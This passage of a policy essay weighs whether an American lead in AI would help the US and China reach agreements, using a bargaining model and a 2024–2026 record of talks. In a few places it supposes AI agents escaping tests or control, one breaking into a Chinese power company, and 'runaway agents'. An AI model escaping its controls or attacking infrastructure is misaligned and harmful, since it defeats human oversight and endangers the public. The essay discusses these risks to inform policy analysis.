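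The best reply to Fearon is that these measures, such as China putting submarines in a lake, take time. If AI gave the leader a usable first strike within a few months, the follower might not be ready. Fearon accepts that delays could matter, at least for conventional forces, and that new measures to protect a deterrent could create new dangers. He also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

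Aschenbrenner and Fearon also disagree about how to treat AI abilities that nobody can yet describe. Aschenbrenner expects new kinds of weapons, perhaps including some that disable nuclear weapons from a distance. Fearon objects that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This is a reasonable objection to planning around imaginary weapons, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible.

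Fearon has the stronger case for the leads measured so far, because seven months at the present pace would not be enough time for the leader to design, build and test a way to destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon. His case would be weaker if a software explosion packed many generations of progress into those months. So whether an AI lead would be decisive depends largely on r and the generation time, the same disputed numbers that determine whether the lead grows.

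### False beliefs about a lead

Karl Mueller warns that governments act on what they believe, and this applies even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, and that states losing ground might be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An AI lead might therefore help to cause a nuclear war even if it could never enable the leading state to win one.

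Because beliefs matter, Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Aschenbrenner's deal from strength requires nearly the opposite, since it works only if China is convinced that it will lose.

Mueller doubts that the American government could control the message, because AI companies attract investment by making dramatic predictions. Officials do not always try to calm the discussion either. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could dismiss such statements as salesmanship or take them as a warning.

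The follower may also define winning differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want to use AI as a powerful tool (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with these beliefs could agree that it was seven months behind without thinking it was losing.

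### Wait, settle or attack

A follower's best move depends on how it expects the lead to change. Suppose it is bargaining over a prize worth 100, and the leader offers it 30. Attacking now, while the follower still has a reasonable chance of success, is worth 25. By waiting, it can get 50 later if the lead fades but only 5 if the lead becomes decisive.

If the follower thinks there is an 80% chance that the lead will fade, waiting is worth 41 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5), so it refuses the offer of 30. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, waiting is worth 14, and it would rather accept. But if it doesn't trust the leader to keep its promise once the lead is decisive, which is the commitment problem again, it attacks instead of waiting.

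| What the follower believes | Value of waiting | Best move if it trusts the offer of 30 | Best move if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance that the lead will fade | 41 | wait | wait |
| 50% chance that the lead will fade | 27.5 | settle | wait |
| 20% chance that the lead will fade | 14 | settle | attack |
| 20% chance that the lead will fade, but nuclear deterrence will hold | 38 | wait | wait |

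The last row represents Fearon's view. It assumes that the follower can still get 35 when it is far behind, because the leader can't safely threaten its vital interests. Waiting is then worth 38 (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 35), and the follower has no reason to attack. A deal is still possible, but the leader has to offer at least 38.

Suppose both governments agree that the lead is seven months today, but the leader puts the chance that it will fade at 20% and the follower puts it at 80%. The leader believes that the follower's best alternative to a deal is an attack worth 25, so it considers an offer of 30 generous. The follower finds the same offer insulting because it expects 41 from waiting. Their disagreement about whether the lead will last is enough on its own to prevent a deal.

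The leader could show the follower that its AI was rapidly improving itself. If this persuaded the follower that the chance of the lead fading was only 20%, the follower would stop waiting. It would accept 30 if it trusted the leader and attack if it did not. Threatening to destroy the follower's AI in return might not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose from such an exchange than the leader does.

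In Fearon's case, the same evidence would have much less effect. If the chance that the lead will fade dropped from 80% to 20%, the value of waiting would fall only from 47 to 38. But this holds only while the follower believes its nuclear weapons will protect it. If the leader convinced the follower that AI would soon make those weapons useless, the value of waiting would fall to 14. A follower that did not trust the leader would then attack, even if its weapons would have kept it safe.

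## What happened in talks on AI between the United States and China

Since 2024 the United States and China have announced four small agreements on AI: a shared position on nuclear weapons, a promise of talks, a dialogue with a channel for reporting incidents, and a principle about military AI. The measured American lead changed considerably between announcements. If a clear lead makes agreement easier, the two governments should have agreed to more when the lead was large and hard to dispute.

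### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

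The Lima understanding included no way to verify compliance. It also required very little, since neither government had proposed to let a machine launch its missiles. Such an agreement is useful if it stops generals from gradually automating launch decisions, but reaching one does not require one state to be stronger than the other.

Epoch AI later estimated that the American lead was small at the time. But few people outside DeepSeek knew in November how good its R1 model would be when it came out in January, so American officials may have overestimated their lead.

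### Claude Mythos Preview and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking capabilities. By the end of that month the gap on Epoch's index had grown to 11 points. If Beijing was going to conclude from public evidence that it was far behind, this was a likely time for it to do so.

Anthropic's decision was a fairly believable signal of strength, because a company that turns customers away loses revenue. But a company can also benefit from making its product sound dangerous. Chinese officials could not try the model themselves, so unlike Stalin after Hiroshima, they had to rely on reports from Anthropic and the few organisations with access.

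Washington also worried about keeping its lead. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If Kratsios was right, Chinese developers knew that American models were better but had a way to catch up without a deal.

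Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. On that occasion, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Americans could discuss AI because they were in the lead. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals of any kind, and the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

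The order of events fits the idea that a display of strength makes a rival more willing to negotiate. Mythos may have helped put AI on the agenda, but it cannot explain why the meeting took place, because Trump had accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing the previous November. When the American lead looked clearest, the two governments agreed only to talk again.

### The September agreement

The US lead then appeared to shrink. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had fallen to 6%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on Epoch's index. A Chinese official could cite either as evidence that waiting would favor China.

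American and Chinese officials met on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had also held their first dialogue on AI, as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

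Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 25th, analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and a channel for incidents, and China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

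| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government kept calling it AI in its own account, and so did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference in style may be harmless, but it shows that two governments can describe the same agreement differently, even on a point they had supposedly settled.

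Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. A quick warning from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But the channel would not help if American officials decided the case was too minor to report.

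Still, this was more than the two governments had achieved in May, when the lead was larger on both Epoch's and Bloomberg's measures. Supporters of negotiating from strength can answer that the September agreement grew out of the promise made in May, and that diplomacy always takes a few months. That delay also makes it hard to tell what size of lead might have produced a given agreement.

### What was supposed to happen in November

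China had specific plans for the next round. A person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would discuss concrete issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three. The first is a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including a definition of a serious loss of control. The second is a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The third is to place the talks in a wider framework in which more countries would be heard.

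American officials had already rejected much of the third. Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme of control".

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on who is ahead, though exchanging them would not require either to reveal its results. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

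A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported plans to draw up an action plan for building "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

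Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

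The principle covers much more than the Lima understanding, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but two governments could disagree about whether a cyberattack on a port or a swarm of drones over a disputed reef was a major military action. Human involvement could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer switches the system on and watches. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the principle would work.

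An agreement to keep drones under human control would be very hard to verify. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its operator made the decisions, since a software change could switch the same drone to autonomous control. A state that feared losing a war because its officers were too slow would have a strong reason to make that change.

It is less clear whether the dialogue took place. The leaders' conversation about superintelligence may have counted as the promised exchange, or officials may have held a separate session around the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Abiri thought the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the early reports mentioned a common scale of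 risks or a rule for reporting incidents, the two results the Chinese negotiator had hoped for.

### What they agreed and what they left out

The United States and China have agreed to talk, set up a channel for warnings, and keep humans involved in some military decisions. They have not announced a limit on the size or abilities of any AI system, a cap on computing power, or inspections of data centres or laboratories.

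A deal from strength is supposed to persuade the follower to give something up. But if a warning channel makes an accidental crisis less likely and takes almost no effort to run, both governments will want it whether the leader's chance of winning an unrestrained race is 50% or 95%. Relative strength hardly affects that decision, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether a power asymmetry makes agreement easier.

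The Chinese negotiator's plans would be a better test. If a state faced penalties for failing to report an incident, it might have to reveal that one of its secret models could break into a military network. The state with the stronger models would probably reveal more than it learned, so it might refuse terms that its rival wanted, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expects.

| Date | What the governments announced | American lead, from the nearest estimates |
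|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 3 to 4 points (Epoch AI) |
| May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | 11 points in April (Epoch AI), 9% in May (Bloomberg) |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | 5 points in July (Epoch AI), 6% in June (Bloomberg) |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | around 3%, reported in October (Bloomberg) |

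At face value, the table suggests that agreement is easier in a close race than when one side has a clear lead, since the agreements became more specific as the gap narrowed. But the size of the gap in the last row depends heavily on how it is measured, and Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in November.

### How each side describes its position

American officials have drawn different conclusions from their country's lead in AI. In May Bessent gave it as a reason to talk. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both statements could be sincere, since a country that is ahead can welcome talks that protect it from accidents and still refuse limits that might help its rival catch up.

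Trump's reluctance is a problem for the idea of negotiating from strength, which assumes that the leading country will want a deal once it is far enough ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a 90% chance of winning is willing to pause, because racing can hardly improve its chances. Trump seems to have reasoned that a limit would endanger the lead, which makes more sense if he thinks the lead is small or easily lost than if he thinks it is secure. He might also value winning more than he fears an accident. Berkowitz notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race.

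Chinese officials describe the relationship as cooperative and do not present China as the losing side. The commerce ministry attributed September's results to mutual respect and "win-win cooperation", and Xi spoke in Shenzhen of a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. At the dinner where Bessent spoke on 10 November, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology and for managing differences carefully, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). In September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing valued the talks as a way to advance AI.

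A government would demand equal treatment whether or not it privately thought it was far behind, but the demand affects what Beijing could accept in public. Under Aschenbrenner's offer, China would sign because it had lost. Chinese leaders who had promised their people an equal relationship might reject those terms even if they found the substance tolerable. If the country ahead in AI wanted China to sign, it could present the same exchange as a bargain between equals.

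Chinese experts who have discussed the AI gap in public mostly describe it as small, and Chinese academics have been more hopeful about cooperation than American commentators. None of these Chinese experts or academics expects to negotiate from a position of defeat. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and said the meeting had helped bring the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

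Export controls are China's most consistent complaint. Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS, concluded that Beijing wanted to use the May summit to prevent new tariffs and controls and to gain time. A government that wants more time presumably expects its position to improve. Beijing would then have reason to accept talks, because they delay a confrontation, but refuse limits, because they might make the present gap permanent.

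The controls also leave the United States with less to offer, since it could otherwise supply chips before China carried out its side of a deal. The Trump administration tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. China still agreed to the principle on military AI, so it evidently did not insist on chips in return. It might have done so if the United States had asked it to close a data centre.

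### Dangerous systems, trade and summits

Fear of AI itself could explain the agreements, regardless of who was ahead. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for September. The agreement came after prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation for weeks. Bessent wanted the hotline and the dialogue to produce a shared understanding of major risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), and the Chinese negotiators wanted rules for models that escape control.

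This explanation fits what the governments agreed to well. Two states worried about runaway agents would want a hotline to warn each other about them, while a state that was merely impressed by its rival's models would have no particular reason to ask for one. The explanation also fits Fearon's argument that a greater expected loss from conflict makes more settlements acceptable to both sides. But fear was evidently not strong enough to produce limits on development.

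Bessent, who runs the US Treasury, did the negotiating because the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade consultations. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the department responsible (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). The agenda in those months also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of soybeans and coal, and rules for investment (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January.

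In a package that large, either government might accept a modest promise on AI to keep the rest of the talks friendly. Beijing might have agreed to an AI channel to get lower tariffs, and Washington might have accepted a dialogue to sell soybeans. If so, the relevant balance of power was in trade, where China has advantages of its own.

The leaders also needed something to announce. They planned to meet four times in 2026, and a summit that produces nothing embarrasses both sides. A dialogue or a principle is convenient to announce because it requires no new law, little money and no concession that opponents at home could attack. Trump set the date of the September visit at a state dinner on 14 May, before Bloomberg made its estimate of 6%. The size of the gap on the day of the announcement is therefore very unlikely to have determined when the two governments announced an agreement.

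These explanations can all be partly right, and the record isn't enough to tell them apart because every announcement came at or around a summit that also dealt with other subjects. An AI agreement signed soon after a serious incident, with no summit planned, would be evidence that fear was the motive, and one that collapsed along with the trade truce would be evidence that trade was. Bessent said the military principle had "nothing to do with competition". He had an interest in presenting it that way, but if he meant it, the agreement was not an example of using a lead to get a deal.

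### Why talking might still make strength clearer

The talks could affect later bargaining even if the lead did not cause them. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could hope to learn the same about the United States. If both governments learn enough, their estimates of who is ahead should move closer together, and by Blainey's logic a more serious agreement would become easier to reach.

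The officials recommended the talks partly because Americans might discover where China was weak. A Chinese delegation that reads such remarks will say less and may try to mislead. Governments are most likely to be open about matters that neither side can use against the other, such as how to stop an AI agent from escaping a test, but these reveal little about who would win a conflict.

### How little four events can show

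Suppose six out of ten agreements come under a clear lead according to one theory, and four out of ten according to a rival theory. If May 2026 was the only one of the four agreements that came under a clear lead, the chance of that result is about 15% under the first theory and 35% under the second. If the two theories were considered equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 31%.

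That change is modest and depends on how one classifies a single event. An analyst who trusted Wang's estimate more than Bloomberg's might also count November 2026 as a clear lead. Two of the four agreements would then have come under a clear lead, an outcome equally likely under both theories, and the analyst would return to 50%.

Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats the four agreements as independent. Three involved the same two presidents within six months, and each prepared the way for the next. A list of agreements also leaves out the months when officials could have agreed but did not, just as a list of threats leaves out countries that gave in before anyone threatened them.

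The estimates in the table also come from outsiders, but Blainey's theory is about what leaders believe. Historians learned what Stalin privately told his diplomats only when his files became available decades later. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether Xi thought in September that China was two months or two years behind, or whether Trump thought the same.
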